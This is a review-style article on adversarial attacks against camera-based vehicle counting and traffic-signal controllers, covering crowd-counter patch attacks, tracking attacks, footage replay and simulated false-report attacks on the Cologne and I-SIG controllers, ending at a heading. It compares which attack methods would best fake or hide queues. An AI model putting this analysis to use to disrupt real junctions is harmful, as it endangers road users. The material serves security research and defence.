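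*Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (Usaid, Silaych and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-stage system that would control traffic signals using camera images. The first stage turns a frame into a density map, the second forecasts how the map will change, and the third chooses the signal phases. When the design was published in October 2026, only the first stage had been tested. The other two had not yet been trained, so no signal, real or simulated, had run on the estimator's counts.

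The study used density maps because object detection worked badly at this crowded junction. In one frame, a YOLO detector found only nine objects and labelled a distant vehicle a boat.

The data consist of 40 frames from one surveillance camera, taken 30 seconds apart and covering about 20 minutes of traffic if there were no breaks. Each frame shows between 12 and 49 vehicles. The researchers marked every vehicle with a dot and spread each dot into a small blob whose values add up to one. They then shrank each frame to 72 by 72 pixels and trained a network to produce the resulting map of 18 by 18 cells from it.

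Usaid and colleagues trained the network five times, each time holding back a different set of eight images for testing. The mean error was 3.32 vehicles, or 14.5%, and ranged from 2.00 to 4.82 across the five rounds. They also used the held-back images to choose which version of the network to keep, so the error on new images is probably somewhat higher. Averaging the five networks reduced the error to 1.44 vehicles, but four of the five had already trained on each image, and the researchers warn against treating that figure as a result for new images. The largest errors came from the frames with the fewest vehicles, where the estimate was off by four or five out of 12.

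### How two brightness levels could add six vehicles

Usaid and colleagues did not test any attack, but the size of their input makes a convenient example. A colour frame of 72 by 72 pixels has 15,552 values, which the software scales to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Suppose that the estimator behaved like the simple weighted sum described earlier. Each weight is then a sensitivity, the number of vehicles the count would gain if that value rose by one unit. Let the perturbation limit be 2/255, or two brightness levels in an ordinary image, and let the average sensitivity be 0.05 vehicles per unit, ignoring signs. If every change pushes the count upwards, the shift is

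15,552 × 0.05 × 2/255 ≈ 6.1 vehicles.

Reversing every change would remove 6.1 vehicles instead. For random changes, with sensitivities of equal size, the typical shift would be

√15,552 × 0.05 × 2/255 ≈ 0.05 vehicles,

which is about 125 times smaller. Usaid and colleagues added random noise to their training images, which may help with grain but offers no assurance against aligned changes.

A shift of 6.1 vehicles is nearly twice the estimator's mean error. A frame with 12 vehicles would give a count of about 18, and one with 49 would give about 55. Ordinary errors that vary from frame to frame tend to cancel out over several minutes, but an attacker can shift the count in the same direction in every frame.

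The sensitivity of 0.05 is an assumption, and the weighted sum can hold only for small changes to the image, because a real network's sensitivities change as the image does. If every value moved by a full unit in the direction that raises the count, the formula would add 778 vehicles to a frame that holds at most 49. Attackers therefore take many small steps and recalculate the sensitivities after each one.

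The last step of the Jaipur network replaces negative densities with zero, so an attack can remove at most the vehicles that the map already contains. There is no comparable limit on how many vehicles an attack can add.

The camera records frames of 720 by 480 pixels, which the software shrinks before the network processes them. Each pixel in the smaller frame replaces about 67 in the original. Anyone altering the original video would have to account for this shrinking, which is easier if they know how the software does it.

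Usaid and colleagues plan to give the controller the whole map for each approach, so that it can distinguish a congested lane from a free-flowing one. An attacker could then shift density from one lane to another without changing the total count, so a check on the total would not reveal the attack.

### Tests on crowd counters

No one appears to have published an attack on a vehicle-counting dataset. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) warns that imperceptible image changes threaten drone-based traffic monitoring, but it cites evidence only from general image recognition and drone guidance. The most similar systems tested against attacks are networks that count people in crowds, some of which can also count vehicles. *CSRNet* (2018) introduced one such network and tested it on 1,244 images of congested traffic containing 46,796 vehicles. Researchers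 have since attacked CSRNet repeatedly, but on pictures of people.

The experiment most like the worked example is by Liu, Salzmann and Fua (2019), in *Using Depth for Pixel-Wise Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Crowd Counting*. They had white-box access and changed each pixel value by at most 15 on the scale of 0 to 255. In one picture of 51 people, the estimate fell from 51.8 to 18.1. Across a large set of images with about 66 people each, altering only a quarter of each image raised the mean error from 4.3 people to between 60 and 65, depending on the variant of the attack.

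Results varied considerably between scenes. On video from a fixed indoor camera with about five people in view, the same attacks raised the mean error from 0.5 people to between 1.7 and 3.1. This error was smaller than in dense crowds but still a large share of the total count. With its fixed camera and small count, the indoor scene resembles a quiet junction more closely than a dense crowd does.

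Liu, Salzmann and Fua also tried a limit of 1, at which the mean error on the larger set was only about 6. When the limit rose to 15, the added error grew by a factor of more than 30, compared with the factor of 15 expected from a weighted sum. Part of the difference may come from how they measured error, since a small shift corrects some existing errors while it worsens others. Still, the result suggests that simple multiplication may not be a reliable way to adapt the six-vehicle example to another limit.

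In *Towards Adversarial Patch Analysis and Certified Defense against Crowd Counting*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2021) optimised adversarial patches to make five crowd-counting networks output ten times the true number of people. A patch covering 0.07% of the image raised CSRNet's mean error from 68 people to 113, and one covering 5.06% raised it to 464.

For their black-box test, they optimised one patch on CSRNet and two other networks together, then reported errors for all five networks, including those three. CSRNet's error of 425 in that test is therefore weak evidence of how the attack would affect an unknown system. On the two networks not used in the optimisation, the largest patch raised the error from 110 to 164 and from 101 to 170, whereas the white-box attack had raised both above 400.

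In *Harnessing Perceptual Adversarial Patches for Crowd Counting*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) designed patches to transfer better between networks, each covering about 0.83% of the image. A patch optimised on the network DM-Count raised the mean error of another network, BL, from 62 people to 748. But patches optimised on other networks raised SASNet's error from 53 to at most 57. On photographs of busy streets in Shanghai, a patch optimised on CSRNet raised DM-Count's error from 7 to 27 and SASNet's from 6.4 to 7.2. An attacker who does not know which network is in use could therefore increase the error greatly or only slightly.

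They also tried to make people disappear from the count. The table gives the mean error, in number of people, when they optimised the patch on the same network they attacked.

| Network | No patch | Patch to raise the count | Patch to lower the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCNN | 108.0 | 908.7 | 121.5 |
| CSRNet | 67.0 | 568.4 | 72.9 |
| CAN | 59.9 | 513.3 | 67.2 |
| BL | 61.8 | 1,090.9 | 64.7 |
| DM-Count | 58.2 | 751.3 | 66.2 |
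| SASNet | 52.8 | 200.0 | 55.9 |

A patch is evidently much better at adding people than at removing them, probably because a small region can hold an almost unlimited amount of false density, while the real people are mostly beyond the patch's influence. A faint change spread over the whole image does not have this limitation, as the fall from 51.8 to 18.1 shows. An attacker targeting a traffic camera would therefore do better to use a patch to fake a queue and a faint change to hide one.

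Invisible changes may also fool more than one type of counter. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations with Cross-paradigm Transferability on Localized Crowd Counting*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, presents an attack on both crowd counters that use density maps and those that mark each person with a point. The attack lowers the peaks of the density map and the confidence scores of the points, with changes that are hard to see. If it also works on vehicle counters, choosing an unusual type of counter would offer little protection.

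Both patch studies include physical tests. Wu, Zou and colleagues printed a patch and photographed it in a shopping mall, where the five networks' counts were wrong by 77% to 983%. Three networks counted far too many people and two counted far too few, although the patch was meant to raise every count. Liu, Li and colleagues took 110 photographs with a phone 1 to 5 metres from their patch and measured a mean error of 135 people on a network they had not used to make it. A camera above a junction is usually much farther from its subject, and distance was a major reason why printed patterns on vehicles failed.

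### Guarantees for a count

The evidence for most defences against adversarial examples comes from trials in which researchers attack the defended model. A certified defence has a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack of a stated kind, including attacks not yet invented.

Wu, Zou and colleagues propose a defence called randomized ablation, which keeps a small random selection of pixels, 45 in their main version, and blanks out the rest. If none of the 45 lies inside the patch, the patch cannot affect the output. For a patch that covers a share p of the image, the chance of this is roughly (1 − p)⁴⁵, or 57% for a patch covering 1.25% of the image and 10% for one covering 5.06%. The published figures are higher, at 66% and 18%, and seem to be based on a larger image.

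The guarantee covers the positions of the highest values in the density map but does not limit the error in the count, the number a signal controller would need. The defence reduced CSRNet's error under the largest patch from 464 to 342, but raised its error on unaltered images from 68 to 75. Under the attack by Liu, Li and colleagues, the defence reduced MCNN's error from 909 to 249, but CSRNet's error was 621 and CAN's was 700, both higher than without the defence.

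*Bound Tightening Network for Robust Crowd Counting* (Wu, 2024) calculates bounds on the count itself. The method replaces each pixel value with a range, from ε below it to ε above it, and calculates layer by layer how far the output could move. For a weighted sum, the result is exact, as with the 6.1 vehicles above. In a deep network, the ranges widen at each layer because the calculation ignores how the values depend on each other, so the calculated change may be much larger than any attack could achieve.

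With pixel changes limited to 1/255, the guaranteed ceiling on an ordinary MCNN's mean error was 2,967 people, too loose to be useful. Wu then trained the network to keep the ranges narrow, which lowered the ceiling to 157 but raised the error on unaltered images from 110 to 121. On the Shanghai street photographs, the ceiling fell from 667 to 39, while the error on unaltered images rose from 25 to 35. A city using the retrained network would have to accept the larger error every day, even if no attack ever came. The guarantee also covers only small changes to pixel values, so it does not apply to a patch.

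### False vehicles and broken tracks

Many traffic systems use an object detector and tracking software instead of a density map. *Intelligent ROI-Based Vehicle Counting Framework for Automated Traffic Monitoring* (Abdelwahab, Al-Ariny and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which gives each tracked vehicle an identity number and adds one to the count when the vehicle crosses a line in the image. It processes only a narrow band around that line. Its counts were exactly right on three videos with no attack.

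Counting only vehicles that cross a set line in the image limits what an attacker can do. A false detection box that flickers at the edge of the image adds nothing to the count because it never crosses the line. To change the count, the attacker must create a false vehicle that crosses the line, hide a real one as it crosses, or break a real one's track at the right moment so that the software counts it twice or misses it.

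In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues tested in November 2026 whether tracking can compensate for a detector's errors. Their results come from driving scenes in CARLA, a simulator for automated driving, and not from roadside video. They attacked YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, each combined with four tracking programs, and let every pixel value change by up to 8 out of 255. The attack raised the confidence of all candidate boxes and shrank them, which filled the picture with small false detections.

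Tracking did not filter out the errors. The main measure combines the accuracy of the boxes with the consistency of the identities, and a perfect score is 100%. With YOLOv3, it fell from 53–56% to 15–17%, depending on the tracking program. With YOLOv4, it fell to 25–27%. A second measure, which subtracts errors from a perfect score, fell to −773% in the worst case, or nearly nine errors for every real object.

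Those numbers would probably overstate the effect on a vehicle count. Wu, Chan and colleagues also tried adding the same pixel changes to every frame, and the resulting false boxes were mostly labeled as birds by YOLOv3 and as chairs by YOLOv4. Software that tracks only vehicles often discards such boxes. The researchers suggest targeting particular labels, which might remove this weakness, but they did not test it.

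Newer tracking networks, which carry information about each object from frame to frame, are also vulnerable. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), an attack on video of pedestrians lowered the same combined score from 60% to 39% for one such network. Adding random noise to the altered video raised the score to 53%, presumably because the noise disrupted the alignment of the changes. For another network, the noise recovered only about one percentage point.

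An attacker can confuse tracking without altering an image. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) describes how a car can transfer its identity number to another car by moving beside it in a certain way. With a simulated roadside camera, this succeeded in 83% of attempts against a simple tracking program called SORT. With two real cars in an empty car park and a camera on a tripod, it succeeded in 5 of 15 attempts, and never against another program. Swapped identities do not necessarily change the vehicle count, but they could corrupt the paths that police in Haidian use for enforcement.

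### Access to the video and the case for replaying old footage

An attacker generally has to add an invisible change directly to the image data. Liu, Li and colleagues chose patches because faint changes lose much of their effect when a camera captures them again. Other attacks target the camera or the training data. Liao, Yan and colleagues, in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, study electromagnetic signals that disturb the cameras of automated vehicles, and *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting* (2022) shows that an attacker who can tamper with the training data can make rain or snow trigger a false count. But precise control of every pixel still requires access to the video stream.

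The counting and tracking experiments did not measure how often outsiders could gain that access. The researchers either started with the digital image or put something in front of the lens, so none of them had to break into a roadside camera. People who can watch a public camera feed cannot necessarily change it, but an attacker could collect frames from the feed and use them to prepare a change.

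An attacker who controls the video could replay old footage instead of altering pixels. A recording of an empty approach would hide a queue, and a recording of rush hour would show one that isn't there. Replay requires no knowledge of the vision model and no optimisation, and it works on any counter because the vehicles in the recording are real. The certified defences would not help, since they protect against changes to an image and a replayed frame is an ordinary image. Replay therefore looks like the better choice for somebody who wants to disrupt a junction for ten minutes.

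An attacker might choose an invisible change over replayed footage because it can go unnoticed for longer. Replayed footage shows the wrong weather, shadows and vehicles. At a junction with adaptive control, the recorded cars would also stop and start out of step with the current lights, which an operator or a simple program could detect. With an invisible change, the video remains live and almost everything in it is correct. An operator who checks the screen because the signal timing seems odd would see the real queue and might blame the controller. With either method, the camera's vehicle counts would still conflict with data from a wire loop or navigation data for the same approach to the junction.

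An attacker also does not have to recalculate an invisible change for every frame. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (Jacob, Shao and Kasneci, October 2025) presented a single change that can be used across a video and is concentrated in the background, and reported that it was more effective than two earlier types of attack. A roadside camera looks at the same background all day, which should suit this approach, although shadows and headlights would alter the scene. An attacker could prepare the change in advance and then add the same numbers to each frame. However, the fixed change that Wu, Chan and colleagues tested was generally weaker than one calculated frame by frame, so the attacker would have less control over the count.

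## False queues and a learned signal controller: the Cologne simulation

A wrong vehicle count causes delay only if the signal controller acts on it. To study that step, researchers usually leave out the camera and give a simulated controller false queue lengths directly. In October 2026, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman did this with a simulation of a real four-way junction in Cologne (*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*). Their controller relies on vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) reports, which are radio messages that send a vehicle's position, speed or surroundings to roadside equipment. The attack alters these reports, not camera images, but the controller would respond the same way to the same false numbers from a camera.

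### How a learned controller chooses a phase

The Cologne controller was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score after each one and gradually learns to favour those that lead to higher scores. Every ten seconds it receives 16 numbers: the queue length in each of eight lanes (two per approach) and the time the first vehicle in each queue has waited. A small neural network converts these into a probability for each of eight phases, none of which gives green to conflicting movements. The junction then runs the most probable phase for ten seconds. If the phase changes, the first three seconds are yellow.

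The score for each decision is

score = (W_before − W_after) / 200 + (Q_before − Q_after) / 40,

where W is the total waiting time of the first vehicles in all lanes, in seconds, and Q is the total number of queued vehicles. If W falls from 120 to 60 and Q from 18 to 14, the score is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Training maximises the sum of future scores, with later ones counting slightly less, so the controller can learn to accept three seconds of yellow now in order to clear a longer queue afterwards. Nobody programs a rule such as "serve the longest queue", though training may produce something close to it.

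The controller has no record of earlier reports. It therefore cannot check whether a queue has grown faster than cars could have arrived.

With no falsified reports, the average wait was 5.3 seconds under the learned controller and 38.9 seconds under fixed-time control. Saleh and colleagues do not describe how they set the fixed timings, so poor tuning may account for part of the gap.

### What the attacker could change

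The attacker in the simulation controls the reports from the northern approach and can only add vehicles to the queues in its two lanes. The reports still include the real vehicles, the true waiting times and the true queues on the other three approaches. The researchers set limits of 4, 10 and 20 false vehicles per lane, or 8, 20 and 40 across the approach.

How hard this attack would be in practice depends on the reporting system. If one roadside device sends a total for the whole approach, the attacker needs to compromise only that device. If the system counts individual vehicles, the attacker needs a separate false identity for each fake vehicle. Saleh and colleagues do not claim that a single authenticated vehicle could pass for ten or twenty.

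The simulated attackers differ widely in how much they know about the controller. The simplest add a random number of vehicles, or always add the maximum. A black-box attacker records the queues and waiting times on its own approach, along with the signal phase, and trains a second network to predict the phase. It then calculates which false queue would be most likely to make this imitation of the controller switch from its current choice, and sends that queue to the real controller. A white-box attacker makes the same calculation on the controller itself.

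The table gives the average wait in seconds. Without an attack, it was about 5.

| Attack | 10 false vehicles per lane | 20 false vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| Random number of false vehicles | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Imitation based on one approach | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Imitation based on all approaches | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| White-box, same limits | 17.0 | – |
| White-box, limits dropped | 56.4 | – |

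The white-box results come from a separate set of ten simulation runs, in which the one-approach imitation produced a wait of 16.4 seconds. In the last row, the attacker could raise or lower any of the 16 numbers.

Even with 20 false vehicles per lane, the learned controller kept the average wait below the 38.9 seconds under fixed-time control. An operator who switched to the fixed plan in response would have stopped the manipulation but lengthened the average wait. The learned controller performed worse than the fixed plan only under the attack without limits.

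The controller behind these figures was more vulnerable than most. When the researchers trained five others in the same way, ten false vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, with a range of 10.0 to 13.3, compared with the 15 to 17 seconds in the table. The wait still roughly doubled, so the weakness is not specific to one training run. This test contradicts the paper's limitations section, which says that all results use one trained controller.

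### Why knowledge of the controller added so little

An attacker limited to adding false vehicles in two lanes chooses only how many to add to each. A longer queue generally makes the controller more likely to give that approach a green light, because training rewarded it for clearing queues. The best choice is therefore nearly always the maximum in both lanes, which an attacker can guess without seeing the controller. The imitation predicted the correct phase only 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a version that received data from all approaches, but the resulting waits differed by less than 1.5 seconds.

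Knowledge of the model hardly matters to an attacker who sends false queue lengths, but it may matter a great deal to one who alters images, because nobody can guess whether raising a particular pixel value will raise or lower the count. In the worked example for the Jaipur estimator, random changes had less than a hundredth of the effect of calculated ones. In Cologne, random false vehicles added more than a third as much waiting time as the maximum did (4.5 seconds against 12.2).

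The random attack was probably weaker mainly because it added fewer vehicles. If the random numbers were spread evenly between zero and the limit, a limit of 20 would add ten vehicles per lane on average. The wait with that limit was 16.2 seconds, close to the 17.5 seconds from adding ten every time.

An attack that intervened only occasionally did not change the average wait, which stayed at 5.2 seconds. It acted only when the imitation rated two phases almost equally, which happened in about 4% of decisions. The successful imitation attack altered about 77% of decisions.

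The white-box result of 17 seconds may not be the most harm possible under the limits. The attack is designed to make the controller choose a different phase at each decision, not to maximise delay over the whole hour. An attacker who planned several decisions ahead might cause more delay.

Saleh and colleagues regard the attack without limits as unrealistic, because an attacker who sends false reports can invent vehicles but cannot stop real ones from reporting. That argument is weaker for cameras, because an attacker who controls the video can, at least in principle, hide vehicles as well as add them. One who controls every camera at the junction could fake a queue on one road while hiding the queue on another. But the 56-second result also required access to the controller's inner workings and exact control over every queue length and waiting time, and no camera attack has come close to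 that.

### Who waits longer

Nearly all of the added delay fell on drivers who had nothing to do with the attack. With ten false vehicles per lane, the average wait on the attacker's own approach fell slightly, from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other three it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. (These figures cover only vehicles in the eight controlled lanes, so they do not average out to the 5.3 seconds for the whole network.)

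The attacker's approach had a green light 46% of the time before the attack and 66% during it. The controller also changed phase less often, after 54% of decisions instead of 82%, so the share of time lost to yellow fell from 25% to 16%. The delay therefore came from giving green to the wrong road. A city monitoring for unusually frequent switching would not have noticed the attack.

The attack saved a driver only half a second, and only about a tenth of a second when it always reported the maximum. Disruption is a more plausible motive, and it does not require heavy traffic. With 20 false vehicles per lane, the average wait rose from 2.9 to 20.9 seconds when traffic was 20% lighter than normal, and from 8.3 to 26.3 seconds when it was 20% heavier.

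Real junctions have protections that the simulated one apparently lacked. Saleh and colleagues mention no maximum green or recall setting, either of which would force the controller to serve the other roads periodically. They also tested only one junction, and results can vary widely between junctions. Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, used the same Cologne junction with a different learned controller and added random errors to its vehicle counts, as often too high as too low. The average journey took about 55 seconds without errors and 63 seconds with the largest ones. At a junction in Bullhead City, Arizona, the same kinds of error raised the average journey time from 127 seconds to as much as 1,448.

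At the Bullhead City junction, the journey took 183 seconds under fixed-time control, so the learned controller lost its advantage there, unlike in the Cologne attack. A simple formula that gives green to the phase with the largest difference between upstream and downstream queues kept the journey between 130 and 144 seconds despite the errors. At Cologne, the largest errors affected that formula more than they did the learned controller. Each figure comes from a single simulation run, but the differences are large enough to show that results at one junction don't reliably predict results at another.

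### Colluding vehicles and phantom neighbours

Researchers had studied false reports for several years before the Cologne simulation. A 2018 attack on I-SIG, a conventional adaptive controller, used false data from a connected vehicle. Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, asked whether drivers could save time by cheating a learned controller. They simulated 493 vehicles and 30 signals on a road network based on Monaco, and let 30 of the vehicles each claim to be as many as ten vehicles. The colluding vehicles shared information and learned by trial and error how many to claim.

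| Behaviour of the 30 vehicles | Their average wait (seconds) | Average wait of the others (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 15.3 | 25.3 |
| A random number each time | 3.1 | 34.7 |
| Always ten | 2.0 | 37.6 |
| Learned and coordinated | 1.2 | 40.9 |

As in Cologne, a simple lie worked almost as well as a learned strategy. Vehicles that always claimed ten achieved 94% of the learned strategy's reduction in waiting time. Qu and colleagues suggest updating the controller often, because colluders would need a long time to learn how to exploit each new version. Training for 1,000 rounds on real roads might take more than a year. Frequent updates would do little against vehicles that always claim ten, because that strategy requires no training.

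The selfish motive for colluding is stronger here than in Cologne. Colluding vehicles saved about 14 seconds each on their journeys, while the 463 other vehicles lost about 16 seconds each. For every second the colluders saved, the others lost about 18 seconds in total. This ratio is only approximate because the results for the other vehicles varied widely between random selections of colluders. The average saving shrank as more vehicles joined, because colluders on different roads began to compete for the same green time.

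A year later, Irfan, Rahman and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program to choose how quickly to inject false vehicles into a system that sets its signals according to waiting time. The program learned to cause congestion on chosen approaches.

These attacks need many false identities, which a strict certificate system could make hard to obtain. In *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, Li, Zhu and Feng (2025) of Purdue University studied an attack that needs only one. Some connected vehicles are expected to report the road users that their sensors detect as well as their own position. The team simulated a fake vehicle of this kind, which can create a whole queue by reporting "detected" neighbours that do not exist.

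The controller in the Purdue study uses the number and speed of vehicles on each stretch of road to decide whether to keep the current signal phase or move to the next. Li and colleagues explain that the attacking program receives the same traffic data as the controller but has no access to its inner workings. The program chooses an approach to the junction and decides how many false vehicles to add to each stretch. It was trained with a reward for causing delay and a penalty for each false vehicle.

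The Purdue attack increased average vehicle delay by 62.5%. That is much less than the near-tripling of waiting time in Cologne, but the two studies used different controllers and measures, and the Purdue program was designed to favor using fewer false vehicles than it could. The Purdue study more closely resembles an attack on cameras, because its false data are a list of detected vehicles, which is also what an object detector produces.

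### Could a camera error be that large?

The false queues in Cologne were large compared with the errors that researchers have demonstrated or calculated for traffic cameras. The Jaipur example, which used an assumed sensitivity, gave a shift of about six vehicles for the whole image, or three per lane across two lanes. The smallest false queue that Saleh and colleagues tested in Cologne was four vehicles per lane, but their tables give waiting times only for ten and twenty. The closest reported result is for the random attack with a limit of ten, which may have added about five vehicles per lane and raised the average wait to 9.8 seconds.

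Attacks on crowd counters have produced much larger errors, so errors of 20 or 40 vehicles may be possible. But the errors were far smaller in a scene with few people, and the attack in Cologne would tend to empty the targeted road by giving it more green time. A camera attacker would then have to maintain a false queue of ten vehicles per lane on a nearly empty road.

The camera's range is another limit. Al Rafi and colleagues, drawing on US handbooks, give video-based vehicle sensors a range of about 60 metres. If each queued car takes up 7.5 metres, about eight fit in each lane. Four false vehicles would take up 30 metres, ten would take up 75 and twenty 150. Software that places each detected vehicle on a map of the lanes could reject the longer queues as impossible. With a density map, engineers could cap the total at the number of cars that fit on the road.

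An attacker who hides real vehicles does not face this limit, but Saleh and colleagues did not test hidden vehicles separately. Random missed detections give a partial indication of the effect. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) varied the share of lanes with missed detections and the share of vehicles missed in those lanes. The share of vehicles missed affected traffic much more. If the same holds for deliberate attacks, hiding most of the cars on one road would disrupt traffic more than hiding a few on every road.

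### The missing experiment between image and signal

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have altered camera images, passed them through a vision model to a signal controller and measured the resulting delay. The image studies stop at a wrong label or count, which the signal studies take as their starting point. Combining the two sets of results gives only a rough idea of the risk, because the errors were measured on different scenes and the researchers chose the sizes of the false queues.

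Some related experiments simulate traffic with imperfect detectors but no attack. In *Traffic Co-Simulation Framework Empowered by Infrastructure Camera Sensing and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), learned controllers received YOLOv5 vehicle counts from simulated cameras on signal poles. The researchers had not tuned the detector for this view, and in heavy traffic it sometimes counted up to 20 cars too many or missed 10. Those errors are totals for the whole road network, so they are far less severe than 20 false vehicles in a single lane. For laser sensors, *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) reports that delays at a simulated Singapore junction were substantially higher with realistic detection errors than with idealised sensors in most scenarios.

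*MDRC* (2026) presents a method for recovering usable traffic data from corrupted sensors and includes adversarial tests in simulation. Its real-world test used recorded sensor data with some channels blanked out, not altered images.

The tools for the missing experiment now exist. *VLMLight* (2025) introduced a traffic simulator that renders camera views of a junction, but without varied weather or lighting. *VLALight* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, September 2026) presented a model that takes video from four roadside cameras and selects the next signal phase, which runs for 25 seconds. On a simulated New York network of 196 junctions, the average journey took 976 seconds with this model, compared with 1,009 seconds for the best competing method, which received exact traffic data from the simulator. Zhang and colleagues report no test with altered video.

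Such a test would be worth running on a whole network, because VLALight passes each junction's traffic estimates to neighbouring junctions. An altered video could therefore affect the signals at junctions whose own cameras work properly.

Similar experiments have been done in other fields. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) altered the screen images that learned programs used to play four Atari games. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.1% of its range cut the program's score by half or more. An ordinary video file would round away a change that small, which is about a quarter of one brightness level, but larger changes also worked. Each altered image affected the program's next move, which in turn affected the images that followed. At a junction this effect would be slower, because a badly timed green light changes the queue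 over minutes.

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), researchers placed a patch on the road in the CARLA driving simulator and let a self-driving program drive a car towards it. The car stopped and failed to complete its route in all three trials when the patch had been optimised for the simulator's lighting, but the attack failed without that step. A patch for a traffic camera could also fail if it is not optimised for the lighting.

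## One false vehicle and a conventional adaptive controller: the I-SIG study

The Cologne controller learned its behaviour by trial and error, but false data can also mislead a controller that follows explicit rules. The best-documented case is the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), which the US Department of Transportation sponsored. I-SIG uses messages from connected vehicles to time signals, and in tests at real junctions in Arizona and California it reduced total delay by 26.6%. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) showed in simulation that a single vehicle sending false data could more than cancel that gain.

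Connected vehicles sign their messages with digital certificates, and the researchers assumed that the certificates work. The attacker's car in this study uses its real identity to send correctly signed messages that contain a false position and speed. It can do this from outside the traffic, for example while parked at a nearby petrol station.

### How I-SIG plans its phases

I-SIG estimates each vehicle's arrival time by dividing its distance from the stop line by its speed. It enters the results in a table with a column for each of eight phases and a row for each second from 0 to 130. Row 0 holds the vehicles that have already stopped.

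The software plans in stages. One stage contains the main road's phases, including its left turns, and the next contains those of the side road. At the start of each stage, the software compares possible green times and phase orders, and estimates for every vehicle

delay = time at which it can leave − time at which it arrives.

The controller looks for the plan with the smallest total delay and skips any phase that no vehicle has requested. It applies the green times for the first stage only, then plans again with fresh data.

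Ideally, I-SIG would plan enough stages to serve every vehicle within radio range. By default it plans only two, so each phase gets at most one green in the plan and some vehicles may not get through. I-SIG therefore first finds the plans that leave the fewest vehicles unserved, then chooses the one with the least delay among them.

### Why one late vehicle can hold a green

This order of priorities gives a late-arriving vehicle great influence. Suppose 20 cars are waiting on the side road, and the last real car on the main road will reach the stop line in 12 seconds. A false message then reports a slow car on the main road that will reach the line in 40 seconds.

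| Plan for the main road | Vehicles left unserved | Extra waiting on the side road |
|---|---|---|
| End the green after 12 seconds | 1 | None |
| Hold the green for 40 seconds | 0 | 20 × 28 = 560 seconds |

I-SIG would select the second plan, because no amount of delay can outweigh one unserved vehicle. The main road would stay green for 28 seconds with nobody using it. If the false car is due after the phase's maximum green would end, the software can also lengthen the earlier phases so that this green starts later. Either way, every phase in the next stage starts later.

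Chen and colleagues call this the "last vehicle advantage". It depends on the two-stage limit. With four stages, each phase gets two greens in the plan, so the software could end the first green after 12 seconds and serve the late car in the second.

The researchers took 873 snapshots of simulated traffic at medium demand and tried every possible false arrival time and phase on each. With two-stage planning, the most harmful message increased total delay in 99.9% of the snapshots, by 68.1% on average. That was 1,079 seconds shared among roughly 100 vehicles, or about 11 seconds each. With five stages, the average increase was 11.5%. Most of that increase came from false vehicles that triggered a phase the software would otherwise have skipped, or that extended a green by a few seconds. The researchers calculated these delays for each plan with I-SIG's own formula rather than measuring them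 over completed journeys.

Chen and colleagues also calculate that the attack would leave traffic 23.4% worse off than it would be without I-SIG (0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.234). This figure is rough because it combines a saving from one set of tests with an increase from a different, simulated junction.

I-SIG's developers told the researchers that they had chosen two-stage planning because a plan must be ready within the minimum green, typically 5 to 7 seconds. On their roadside computers, two-stage planning took 1.2 seconds or less in 95% of cases, but three-stage planning took more than three seconds, which was too risky once other processing and communication delays were added. In the snapshots without an attack, two-stage planning caused only 6.5% more delay than five-stage planning, so tests with unfalsified data would have given the developers little reason to worry.

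### Mixed traffic and blocked turning lanes

I-SIG has another weakness, which faster roadside computers would not fix. While fewer than 95% of vehicles send messages, the software has to estimate where the rest are. In each lane, it finds the connected vehicle stopped farthest from the junction, assumes that the queue reaches back to it, and allows 6.56 metres per car. A single car that falsely reported stopping 200 metres from the stop line would therefore make the software estimate a queue of about 30 vehicles in an empty lane.

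Chen and colleagues tested both weaknesses in one-hour simulations of a real junction, using traffic volumes they had counted from video. The table gives the average increase in total delay over three runs. The two-stage attacks used late arrivals. The five-stage attacks used false queues, except when 100% of vehicles were connected, because I-SIG then does not estimate unconnected vehicles.

| Share of vehicles connected | Two-stage planning | Five-stage planning |
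|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

The false queues added about a third to the delay in single snapshots, but did far more harm over an hour. Five-stage planning can postpone serving some vehicles, and repeated attacks kept the same vehicles waiting. Left-turn queues outgrew their lanes and blocked the traffic going straight. The software then registered more than 80 vehicles in the straight-ahead lanes, many of them false, and gave the blocked left turn only its minimum green time.

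In the worst-hit period, 22% of vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute. That figure comes from one approach in one run. The table also does not prove that two-stage planning is safer in mixed traffic, because the researchers did not run the false-queue attack against it for a full hour.

### A retest without access to the code

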